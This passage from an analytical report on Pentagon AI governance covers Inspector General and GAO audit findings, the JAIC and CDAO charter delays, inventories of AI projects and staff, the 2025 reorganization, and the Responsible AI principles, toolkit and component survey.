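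The Inspector General's recommendations also led to an argument about how far the JAIC's job extended. One recommendation was for a security classification guide, which tells staff what information they must protect. An Army engineer had told the auditors that not having one was the biggest governance problem on his project, because it was hard to tell when public data used to build an AI tool became DOD data. The Chief Information Officer offered a guide for data that the JAIC produced or modified. The Inspector General rejected this because the law called for guidance on all of the department's AI activities.

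A framework would not have fixed everything the auditors found. They inspected security at four components and two contractors, and all six had weaknesses, such as weak passwords or no review of user activity. Rules against these lapses already applied to every information technology project, including those that used AI, but the people running the projects had not followed them.

### GAO's review of 2022

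GAO's broader review, published in March 2022, came to a similar conclusion. Of the nine strategies and plans that GAO scored, seven fully covered who was responsible for what. Only one fully covered milestones and performance measures, and none fully covered outside events that might prevent DOD from reaching its goals.

GAO scored the main 2018 AI strategy separately and found that it fully met four of the ten criteria and partly met the other six. The strategy partly met the criterion on responsibilities because it described the JAIC's duties but did not connect them to the work of carrying out the strategy.

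Some of the gaps originated with department leadership. In September 2018 the deputy secretary ordered the services to write their own annexes to the strategy but did not specify what they should contain. An Air Force official told GAO that its annex had no section on methodology because the main strategy had none. A Navy official said the Navy left out risk because too few AI systems were in use to provide the data.

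In the survey of 39 organizations, respondents from 20 said that unclear roles and responsibilities made collaboration harder. Officials mostly relied on personal contacts, and 94 percent worked with at least one partner through informal discussions. DOD had also set up a formal executive steering group, working group and nine subcommittees. But an intelligence official said that the services and agencies had poor attendance at the subcommittees and that discussions tended to stay basic. The JAIC's director only co-chaired the steering group, and a senior JAIC official doubted that the structure ensured collaboration with the center.

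The center's formal powers were also modest. Its founding memo "highly encouraged" components to work with it on new AI projects but required them to coordinate only on those above the $15 million threshold. In September 2021 the deputy secretary gave the JAIC's director much stronger authority to find, use and share the components' data and AI models. Less than three months later, the deputy secretary ordered the creation of the JAIC's successor.

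GAO made seven recommendations. By its latest published status, it has closed six.

| What GAO recommended | Status | What DOD did |
|---|---|---|
| More complete AI strategies | Closed | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| A procedure for reviewing the strategy | Closed | Set up an annual review in March 2024 |
| A roadmap for the inventory of AI projects | Closed | Gave the White House budget office a plan for tracking AI investments |
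| Outcomes and performance indicators | Closed | Set outcomes in 2023 and a process for choosing indicators in 2024 |
| A plan for the Joint Common Foundation | Closed | Supplied a roadmap, then dropped the platform for other tools |
| Common AI terminology | Closed | Issued a memo on terms in September 2023 |
| Guidance on who does what | Open | Issued the CDAO's charter in November 2024 but not the directive on components' roles |

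The closures are good evidence that the CDAO did much of the planning work its predecessor had left undone, but weaker evidence that the rest of the department changed. For example, GAO closed the recommendation on terminology because of the September 2023 memo, but its review of the AI workforce found that DOD's plans still used inconsistent terms after the memo came out.

### A charter more than two years late

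The recommendation that remains open concerns the most basic question and was already overdue when the Inspector General's staff returned to the subject in January 2023. They had planned to examine how the CDAO bought AI as well as how it made policy, but they limited their report to strategy and policy after finding the basic policy documents unfinished. They published it in November 2024 as the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office...* (2024).

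When the CDAO opened on February 1, 2022, the deputy secretary gave it until June 1 to issue a chartering directive, the document that sets out an official's duties, powers and relations with other offices. The CDAO was to write it with the department's administration and management office. In June 2024 the directive and a companion instruction on data and AI work were still drafts. One official in the administration office said that with a charter "everyone will understand the rules of the road." Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed across DOD and a shortage of staff in the administration office to publish policies.

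The evaluators found more than 60 directives, memos and other official documents that still named one of the four merged organizations as their owner. The two drafts would cancel or absorb only six of them. Someone trying to follow DOD policy in 2024 could easily have consulted a document whose owner no longer existed as a separate office.

The most concrete harm was a dispute between the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer. The deputy secretary had made the CDAO responsible for creating "digital infrastructure" to help components develop and use AI, while the Chief Information Officer was responsible for the department's information systems. Officials from the two offices disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, particularly for the cloud systems that AI runs on, and both worried that their responsibilities might overlap. The deputy secretary had signed a memo called "Role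 Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" on the day the office opened, but it evidently left these responsibilities unclear.

Relations between the two offices improved during the evaluation. In March 2024 the Chief Information Officer transferred two data-sharing policies to the CDAO, where both offices agreed they belonged. They also began building a joint database to define and track the department's AI spending.

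The CDAO's acting policy chief, John Turner, neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations but objected to parts of the Inspector General's report. One objection was to a small error in the list of strategies that the 2023 strategy had replaced, and the Inspector General corrected it.

The evaluators' more serious objection was that the CDAO might be unable to manage the work without an approved plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy. Turner answered that a working group was already following implementation guidance, which needed no separate approval because the signed strategy gave the CDAO the authority to act. The working group's meetings in March and May 2024 drew people from 44 DOD organizations, which supports his account. The Inspector General accepted the finished guidance and closed the recommendation. Turner's letter dates the guidance to March 2023, eight months before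 the strategy, so GAO's date of March 2024 is almost certainly correct.

Turner also disputed the conclusion that DOD might be missing some of the benefits of AI because the plan and policy were unfinished. He called the claim about missed benefits credible but blamed the department's "organizationally siloed structure" and asked the Inspector General to write that instead. The Inspector General declined, saying the evaluation had produced no evidence for that explanation.

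Turner had a point about the silos, since GAO's 2021 survey had found many of them. The Inspector General also had little evidence on benefits. The evaluators showed that documents were late and officials were confused, but they did not identify any AI project that the missing charter had delayed or damaged. Still, DOD created the CDAO largely to overcome the silos. They may explain why agreement took so long, but they also made a clear charter more necessary.

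The CDAO issued the charter in November 2024, the month the evaluation came out and 29 months after the deadline. DOD officials had told GAO that a broader directive would follow, setting out components' roles when they work together on AI. They had not published it by August 2025, when DOD moved the CDAO under a new boss and had to start revising the charter. In August 2026 officials were still circulating the revised charter and the directive within the department, and they now expect to finish both by April 2027, five years after GAO recommended the guidance.

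### Counting the projects

While DOD argued about roles, it was trying to find out how much AI it had. An office cannot spot duplicate projects or check risky ones if it doesn't know they exist. The 2020 auditors noted that the Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was using data analysis for the same purpose. They suggested the two services could build one tool together.

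In December 2020 Congress gave the JAIC's director 120 days to produce an inventory of AI projects. The center searched budget documents and sorted what it found into three groups: core AI, AI enabled and AI enabling. The inventory, delivered in April 2021, listed 685 projects and budget accounts that included AI. Only 135 of them had appeared in the department's information technology budget, where components were supposed to report AI work, so finding the other 550 was an achievement.

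Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* lists about 232 projects for the Army, 215 for the Navy, 125 for combatant commands and other defense organizations, 80 for the Air Force and 33 for the Marine Corps. Only about 70 of the 572 projects in the three largest groups had procurement money. Nearly all the rest were still in research and development.

JAIC officials told Congress that the inventory excluded classified projects and anything funded from operations and maintenance accounts, including the JAIC's own operating budget. They could not estimate how many projects were missing or calculate DOD's total spending on AI, because AI has no budget line of its own and is often part of a larger system such as an aircraft.

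The JAIC planned to fill these gaps with a searchable inventory tool on the Advana data platform. GAO found that the tool's roadmap ended in December 2021, although the JAIC expected the work to take two or three years, and that it gave delivery dates but not the length of each task. These findings led to the recommendation that GAO later closed when DOD gave the White House a plan. By 2024 the CDAO was working on the spending database with the Chief Information Officer, still trying to answer the question Congress had asked in 2020.

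The newest figure, GAO's count of 378 AI use cases for February 2026, is almost 50 percent lower than the 2021 count, but the two numbers can't show a trend because they measure different things. The 2021 list counted projects and budget accounts, many of them for research that nobody was using yet. A use case is a specific situation in which DOD uses AI, and one use case might draw on several accounts.

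Outsiders also have little chance of checking the 378, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the White House budget office's public inventory of federal AI. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, about twice the previous year's total, according to GovExec (2026). The CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) explains that the exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act. In it, the office promised to identify uses that might affect people's rights or safety and to make sure that each one followed the government's rules on managing risk.

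There are good reasons to keep some military uses secret, but the exemption covers the whole department, including the kinds of office tools that civilian agencies list. If DOD defines a use case roughly as those agencies do, 378 use cases also looks low for a department that has spent billions of dollars on AI. That is about a tenth of the total for the 56 agencies.

### Counting the people

DOD has had even more trouble counting its AI staff. In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which posts required AI skills. DOD had described the kinds of AI work and named some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned anyone, or set a timeline, to complete the remaining steps, which were marking those roles in personnel databases, setting up a qualification program and updating the staffing guidance.

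Without that information, DOD can't tell whether it has enough experts or how many it will need. GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set dates for them. DOD partly agreed. In August 2024 it produced a plan to label the work roles by September 2026 and complete the other steps by March 2027, but said it would need more money. When GAO last updated the recommendations, in September 2025, DOD had sent nothing further and both recommendations were still open.

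The CDAO office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI was also short-staffed, with only three of its 10 authorized positions filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

### The move of August 2025

The CDAO had reported to the deputy secretary for three and a half years when Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In his memo of August 14, 2025, Feinberg wrote that the change would put AI strategy and development under one official and bring research closer to operations, so that new tools would arrive faster. The move was also meant to settle who would look after the department's main AI platforms over the long term and who would pay for them.

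The Congressional Research Service calls the CDAO's move from the deputy secretary to the department's chief technology officer "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said that taking an office away from the deputy secretary sends the force the message, "This isn't a priority." Some analysts also warned of new bureaucratic obstacles. Supporters said the CDAO would now be alongside the department's engineers and could move AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network that grouping the department's innovation offices under the chief technology officer was helping the CDAO to move "much more quickly".

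The critics thought the CDAO needed a powerful boss to make other offices cooperate, while the supporters thought it needed to be close to the people who build the technology. The office has now had three bosses, so comparing its record under each is a rough test of the two views.

| Office answered to | Late or missed | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer, 2018 to 2021 | AI definition, due August 2019 and adopted March 2020; governance framework, due March 2020 | AI Ethical Principles, February 2020 |
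| Deputy secretary, 2021 to August 2025 | CDAO charter, due June 2022 and issued November 2024; directive on components' roles | Terminology memo, September 2023; AI strategy, November 2023; CDAO charter, November 2024 |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, since August 2025 | Directive on components' roles, now expected by April 2027 | New AI strategy, January 2026 |

A direct line to the deputy secretary does not appear to have been enough. The charter's worst delays came while the CDAO had one. The dispute over digital infrastructure is the clearest example, because the deputy secretary outranked both offices and had signed the memo they disagreed about. A short clarification could have settled the dispute, but the two offices still disagreed when the evaluators interviewed them. Officials blamed the late charter on too much coordination and too few people to publish policies,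 problems that would have slowed the CDAO no matter whom it reported to.

The supporters' case isn't proved either. The move made one delay worse, since officials had to start updating a new charter before they had published the directive meant to go with it. Mapes, who helps to run the office, was talking about the delivery of AI tools, which the table does not measure. The new strategy of January 2026 came within five months of the move, but the CDAO's main difficulty was always getting other offices to agree on their roles.

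The closest precedent supports the critics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defense officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence". That was only the opinion of some officials about a different office, but Congress found it convincing enough to require, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, that the unit's director report directly to the defense secretary.

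Shanahan's warning about priorities has held up less well, at least among the department's leaders. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the CDAO a 30-day deadline for new metrics, and Feinberg personally ordered the breakup of Advana. Both actions suggest that leaders had not lost interest in the office. However, Shanahan was talking about the message to the wider force. Policy documents can't show how people in the services reacted to the news, but a repeat of GAO's 2021 survey could.

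The August 2025 move may matter most the next time the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagree, because the CDAO now reports through an under secretary, while the Chief Information Officer reports directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. DOD has no published division of responsibilities between the two, and the move makes one more important.

### The new name and the shorter website

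Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, called the November 2026 renaming "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said the office had moved past experimental prototypes. According to Newsroom America, the department also gave the office a new logo and social media accounts and moved its public resources to a new web address, si.mil.

Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The change was also awkward for an office that had struggled for years to get the department to agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. President Trump's order applies to official correspondence, reports, websites and job titles, but existing laws still refer to artificial intelligence, so DOD staff have to use one term in their own documents and another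 when they cite the law. The charter and the roles directive, both unfinished when the name changed, will presumably need new wording too.

The larger loss was information about how the office was organized. Earlier versions of the website had named other officials and positions besides Stanley and Mapes, the two who remained, and Pentagon spokespersons gave Vincent no updated account. The organization chart Vincent linked to dates from February 2025, six months before the office moved.

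The gap was most obvious at the Maven Smart System, where the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, in August 2026. Less than four months later, an anonymous source said the post had changed hands. Savan Kong, formerly DOD's chief experience officer, said reorganizing was normal but "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that without transparency, people might misuse or misapply AI.

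The office was still redesigning the site when Vincent wrote, so some of the names may come back. Until they do, a commander with a complaint about Maven or a congressional aide with a question about it has no public page showing who is responsible.

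## From ethical principles to practice: the Responsible AI program

While officials argued over who ran the Pentagon's AI work, the central office was trying to shape how people built and used the technology. DOD adopted its five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, when the JAIC was less than two years old. Over the next four years, the department followed them with a memo, a plan and a set of online worksheets. A project team using the worksheets has to apply the principles by writing something down or making a decision.

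### The five principles

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers drawn mostly from technology companies and universities and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The board took up AI ethics in 2018, the year Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven. It consulted experts and the public for 15 months before publishing *AI Principles* in October 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted an edited version four months later.

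| Principle | What DOD promised | What could go wrong without it in an image-recognition tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Nobody can name the person who approved the tool |
| Equitable | DOD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | The tool misses vehicles that are common in one region |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and its development, and can audit its methods, data sources and design records | Nobody knows which images trained the model |
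| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them | A unit uses a model built for deserts over a city |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off one that misbehaves | Operators cannot disconnect a tool that floods them with false alarms |

DOD's edits changed what it was promising. The board wanted people to remain responsible for developing and using AI and for its outcomes, but DOD left out the outcomes. The board also said the department should avoid unintended bias that harms people, while DOD promised only to minimize bias. DOD's version is arguably more honest, because no collection of images is free of bias, but it is also harder to break. DOD went further than the board on traceability. The board wanted technical experts to understand the systems, and DOD extended this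 to "relevant personnel", which can include the analyst or pilot who relies on their output.

None of the five principles came with a numerical threshold, a deadline or a penalty. An engineer who agreed with all of them still would not know which records to keep or how much bias was too much.

### A memo and 64 tasks

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to fill that gap in May 2021. In a memo, Hicks reaffirmed the principles and set six tenets, or priority areas, for putting them into practice:

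- Governance, meaning offices and rules for oversight in each component and across DOD.
- Warfighter trust, which depends on training, testing and monitoring that give users good reason to rely on a system.
- The product and acquisition life cycle, with tools and guidance for managing risk from the first idea through purchase to daily use.
- Requirements validation, meaning that DOD writes Responsible AI into the formal requirements for its systems.
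- A Responsible AI ecosystem of allies, companies and universities.
- An AI workforce with the right skills and training.

Requirements validation has the most force of the six. A requirement formally states what a military system must do, and contractors build to it and testers check against it. If a principle never becomes a requirement, whether a project follows it depends on the goodwill of the person in charge.

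The tenets apply to office software as well as weapons. When DOD announced the memo, it said AI could change the department's work "from the battlefield to the back office". Hicks wrote that the department's conduct should reflect its ethical commitments, "including the protection of privacy and civil liberties", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She also argued that DOD needed a "trusted ecosystem" for AI. Ten months later, *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described the department as still wrestling with how to make Responsible AI part of the institution.

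The plan for putting the principles into practice came out in June 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’* reports that Hicks signed the 47-page Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway more than two years after DOD adopted the principles. DOD grouped the Pathway's 64 lines of effort by tenet. Hicks said the document made the policy "tractable for implementation".

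Outside experts were cautiously positive. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had worked at the JAIC, told DefenseScoop, "I think this is the right next step." Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security wanted to see how the plan would work in practice.

DOD's 2023 AI strategy then gave components considerable latitude. GAO notes that they were to carry it out according to their missions, the law, and their own assessment of their maturity. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a CDAO guide, lists questions for that self-assessment, including whether there is a clear line of accountability for decisions based on AI. Because components answer these questions themselves, they can accept weak answers.

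### A toolkit that teams may use or ignore

The CDAO released its most practical product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on November 14, 2023. Its Responsible AI Division built the toolkit with the Responsible AI Working Council, whose members come from across the department, and with experts from universities, industry and government, according to *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Using the toolkit is voluntary.

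The toolkit's core is an assessment called SHIELD, named for its six steps: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve & Innovate, Evaluate Status, Log for Traceability, and Detect via continuous Monitoring. An operationalization is a measurable stand-in for a general idea, such as an error rate for "reliable". Teams work through the steps with the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which helps them find and rank what could go wrong.

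DAGR includes a checklist that helps teams look beyond the software and consider social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability (STOPES) risks. The sustainability category came partly from federal guidance that treated climate change as a security priority.

The toolkit also links to about 70 open-source tools for tasks such as detecting bias in data. In its *RAI Tools List*, DOD says it does not endorse these tools and that staff must still get the usual approvals before using them. DOD planned to replace many of them with its own.

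DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit* page describes two kinds of user. The first is a conventional program with a program manager, data engineers, model developers, designers, senior leaders, and specialists in ethics, testing, privacy and cybersecurity, each of whom gets the questions that apply to their role. The second is a small team, perhaps one person, building something its own unit needs.

### Tracing one image-recognition tool

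Suppose an Army team is building a tool that marks trucks in aerial images so that analysts can find them faster. The questions the team would have to answer come from DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the toolkit.

The team first works out what the tool is for, who will use it, and which laws and policies apply. Then it writes statements of concern, which are short factual descriptions of risks. One for the truck finder might read: "Few of the training images show snow, so the model may miss trucks in winter." The statements stay with the project, and people use them at every later stage to plan fixes.

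Next the team fills in a data card, a standard record of a data set. The idea came from AI researchers who wanted data sets to come with documentation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2021), a set of slides on the DOD principles, recommends that such a record explain where the data came from, why its creators gathered it, what it contains and how they collected it. For the truck finder, the card would describe the aircraft and cameras, the places and seasons in the images, and the people who drew a box around each truck. If half the labelers counted buses as trucks, the team would note that on the card too.

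The team also has to ask subject experts where bias might come from. An experienced image analyst might point out that every truck in the data is on a road, so the model could be learning to recognize roads. The questions also cover users' biases, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. DoD wants teams to deal with such biases through training or design, and then update the data card.

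By this point the team should know enough to decide whether AI suits the job. It must consider whether this type of model fits the task and whether its advantages outweigh its actual and potential disadvantages. If only a dozen images of a rare type of vehicle are known, leaving the work to people might be sensible.

If the project continues, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk, following the questions in DoD's overview. The team then records how serious the risk was, how much remains after any fix and how it will keep measuring the risk. For snow, the team could collect more winter images, or accept the gap and tell units not to use the tool in snow. It also ranks the risks so that people know what to deal with first in an emergency. DAGR suggests starting with data, followed by infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the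 model.

During development the team adds a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and sets a schedule for collecting new images and retraining. DoD asks for the frequency and procedure of these updates. Each retraining produces a slightly different model, so an analyst comparing truck counts from March and June needs to know whether a difference comes from a change in the number of trucks or only from a change in the software.

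When testing begins, the team considers whether users understand how the tool produces its answers and what those answers mean. An analyst who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that an object is a truck may be wrong, since many models' scores do not match actual probabilities. DoD also wants a security review and a new check that the team's measurements suit the intended use. The team then updates its records again, including the statement of how units will operate the tool.

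These records help investigators after something goes wrong. If the tool misses a convoy in January, an investigator can open the data card, see that the data included few winter images, and check whether the team told the unit not to use the tool in snow. The fault might lie with the developers, whoever accepted the risk, or a commander who ignored the limit. Without the records, the investigator would have to rely on people's differing memories of the project.

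The toolkit's weakness is that it leaves every judgment to the team. DoD says DAGR's questions are not "go/no-go criteria" or permission to operate a system. A team could record that users do not understand the scores and field the tool anyway. The record would help an investigator afterward, but it would not have prevented the mistake. If the team is one person, nobody else inside the project can disagree with the answers.

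### Ten components and ten use cases

In a review published on October 14, 2026, GAO examined, among other questions, whether real projects do anything like this. The Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the review in its report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026 and surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the review by the news site Bot Mutiny, lists the components as the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three agencies: one for intelligence, one for maps and imagery, and one for threats from weapons of mass destruction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself.

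EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its AI use case. The components' answers on the other tenets varied more.

| Topic | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
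| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified them, 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |

Components did best at creating oversight bodies, which they can do by issuing a document without changing any system, and did worse on questions about the systems themselves. The four cases without a matching requirement are the most worrying, because testers would have had no formal reason to check for Responsible AI in them. Some may have been small tools with no formal requirements at all, in which case the gap reflects how DOD develops software more than its ethics.

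The four components that had not identified operational risks probably had not used the toolkit for those cases, since listing risks is one of the first things it requires. The officials who answered may also have been unaware of the project team's work, which would be a problem too, because officials who oversee a system should know its risks.

GAO acknowledged that its ten cases cannot represent the whole department. CDAO officials thought even their count of 378 use cases was probably too low. The survey also left out the regional combatant commands, such as Central Command. The components supplied the answers themselves, although GAO also had more than two years to interview officials and read documents. These limits do not undermine the individual findings. Three components did not know whether anyone would monitor their system, which would be a concern in a sample of any size.

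The survey's timing also affects the results. GAO ran it from June 12 to August 14, 2025, near the end of a long gap in meetings of the Responsible AI council. On the last day, Feinberg moved the CDAO under a new boss. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the survey counts describe components that had been working without much central help.

### Classified networks and closed models

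Two of the components' complaints would affect the truck-finding team directly. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A Marine team could presumably read the toolkit's questions on its public website, but it could not run bias-detection software on classified images unless someone approved the software and installed it on the classified network. Much of the military's intelligence and targeting work is classified, so the tools are missing where errors could do the most damage.

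Air Force officials said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the Army team bought its truck finder instead of building it, the team might have to leave most of the data card blank. The Carnegie Mellon slides advised staff to challenge anyone who called a system "opaque" or "unknowable", and to ask questions until they got answers. With a vendor, that works only if the contract requires it to answer.

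Under Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI also means using models without vendors' limits on lawful military use. The strategy gives DOD more freedom to use a company's model but no more information about how the company made it.

The CDAO has plans that could help with both complaints. Its Policy Branch told GAO that it was using policy "sandboxes", joint efforts with other agencies that compare AI use cases with existing DOD policy and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across the department. It would need to include reports like a Marine officer's account of missing tools. Neither branch has said when it will deliver results.

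### A small staff and a council that stopped meeting

The office Oliverio described as short-staffed in February 2026 was the Responsible AI Division, which runs the program. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the division, including an AI ethicist and specialists in systems engineering and program management. GAO did not say which seven jobs were vacant, so it is unclear whether the division had an ethicist.

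CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office reorganized after its August 2025 move. This is plausible, since managers may not want to hire for jobs that could disappear in a few months. But by then the move was six months old, and the memo authorizing the positions was about three years old. DOD was also struggling to count and recruit AI staff well before the reorganization.

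A division of three people could still write guidance, but it could not do much to help with 378 use cases, or 126 per person. Components are supposed to do that work themselves, though they depend on the center for the necessary tools, training and advice.

The Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to spread some of that advice. DOD set it up in May 2021 as a permanent forum where components could share methods and settle problems. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which they attributed to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk.

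The government-wide effort was at least related to the council's purpose. In 2024 DOD reported that it was co-chairing a White House working group to adapt the Responsible AI Toolkit for civilian agencies, which may well have benefited. But the staff doing this work had stopped convening the people who managed AI risk inside the Pentagon.

Officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that working together could have eased. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and found it hard to learn what other components had done. Unlike the evidence on the missing CDAO charter, these accounts describe harm firsthand, though the harm was wasted effort rather than a system failure.

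The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting its members' duties or how often they meet. GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again." CDAO officials had reason to know this risk, because their own office had waited a long time for its charter.

### Twenty-nine unfinished tasks

By April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete, according to CDAO records. The department had expected to be much further along, based on completion targets that Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) found in DOD's strategic management plan for fiscal 2025.

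| Target date | Target | Approximate number of the 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2024 | 56 percent | 36 |
| End of fiscal 2025 | 76 percent | 49 |
| End of fiscal 2026 | 84 percent | 54 |
| Position in April 2026 | 55 percent | 35 |

In April 2026, DOD was therefore still one task short of a target it had set for September 2024. To meet the next deadline, in September 2026, it would have had to finish about 19 tasks in five months with a three-person division.

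The percentage counts every task equally, which is misleading. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component was one of the first tasks finished and probably one of the easiest. Writing Responsible AI into the requirements for a weapon is much harder and could take years. The unfinished tasks may include more of the difficult ones, so the percentage could overstate how far the program has come. Some tasks from 2022 might also be out of date after four years of progress in AI, and dropping those would be reasonable.

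Finishing the tasks on the list would not prove that military AI had become more trustworthy either. GAO found that the CDAO had tracked completed tasks but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself. The CDAO could have reported, for example, how many fielded systems had an up-to-date model card, or how many had changed because of a risk assessment.

The office was already familiar with the idea of such measures. In August 2024 a CDAO briefing listed executive dashboards among its types of Responsible AI tools, according to CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024). The dashboards were meant to show leaders their organization's compliance, status and risk, and would have had little to display without agreed metrics.

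### Two recommendations

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, covering its roles, responsibilities and how often it should meet, and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. DOD agreed with both recommendations, but EconoTimes reported in late October 2026 that both remained open, with no completion date.

The charter should be easy, since the CDAO can draft it for a council it already runs. But it would only require the council to meet, and would give it no power over a component that ignored its advice. The staffing recommendation will be more revealing. DOD agreed to it, although CDAO officials had told the auditors that they did not expect to fill the jobs. DOD might satisfy GAO by hiring seven people, or by giving the division's work to other branches and documenting that they can do it.

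GAO also has reason to be careful about what it accepts as grounds for closing a recommendation. It closed an earlier one on AI strategies partly because DOD's 2023 strategy included the principles of GAO's own accountability framework, which cover areas such as performance and monitoring. GAO concluded that this left the department "better positioned" to use AI responsibly. Two years after that strategy, three of the ten components in the survey did not know whether their systems would be monitored.

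### Does Responsible AI speed adoption or slow it?

DOD has always presented Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. The Pathway argues that troops hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so better testing and clearer accountability will speed adoption. CDAO officials likewise told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to accelerate adoption through assessment, testing and monitoring while cutting policy barriers.

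The argument makes sense for operators. A pilot who gets a false alarm on every flight will soon ignore the tool, whatever the department's adoption targets. The argument is weaker for the officials who decide whether to buy a system, because delays affect them now and they may have changed jobs by the time the system fails.

The opposite view is that reviews and paperwork keep useful tools from troops, and the toolkit shows how this could happen. At the testing stage alone, a team may have to update its statements of concern, impact and risk assessments, operating plan, data card, model card and risk guide. Components have to find the staff for this themselves. A small unit building a simple tool could spend more time on the documentation than on the programming.

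In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, from its networks because of cybersecurity and data concerns, and the dispute offers evidence for both sides. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* quotes Gabriel Chiulli, an Army technology officer, as saying the block "was focused on getting us to a governance framework" for AI in regular use. Governance did slow adoption, since soldiers lost access to a working tool while the Army sorted out its rules.

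But the Army had to set its own rules because the department had no approval that both services accepted. The Responsible AI Toolkit was 17 months old, but it was voluntary, so the Army had no reason to rely on whatever assessment the Air Force had made. The Responsible AI council, where the two services might have discussed the problem, was not meeting. A binding shared standard might have avoided the block, or at least settled the matter before soldiers started using the tool.

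The late CDAO charter is weak evidence that missing governance slows adoption, because the Inspector General named no project that had suffered. The Air Force's trouble learning from other components during the council's gap is better evidence. It suggests that the lack of a working Responsible AI program slowed people trying to set up oversight, though it does not show that they would have fielded any system sooner.

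The spread of GenAI.mil is harder to explain with the department's argument. The CDAO claims that the service has a million users, who began using it while the Responsible AI Division was short of staff and its plan was far behind schedule. People were evidently willing to try a chatbot before the full program was in place. However, drafting an email is low-risk, and the same people might want much stronger assurances about a system that picks targets. Usage figures also do not measure whether users were right to trust the answers.

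The evidence so far best supports a limited conclusion, that missing or conflicting rules cause delays. Nobody has shown that DOD's Responsible AI program sped up a particular system, or that its paperwork delayed one. The department could test this, since Hegseth has already ordered the CDAO to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy. If the CDAO also recorded which projects had completed a SHIELD assessment, and how often users later abandoned or restricted each system, it could compare projects with and without the assessment. Careful teams may be more likely to volunteer for the assessment, so the comparison would be fairer if the CDAO assigned some projects to it at random.

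## Testing AI before and after it reaches troops

Under the "reliable" principle, DOD promised to test each AI system throughout its life. That requires test methods that suit AI, people who know how to use them, and an official who can act on a bad result. The central office has worked mainly on the methods. In mid-2025 the department cut two-thirds of the civilian positions in the independent office that checks the results, though it later restored some of them.

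### Why learned systems are hard to test

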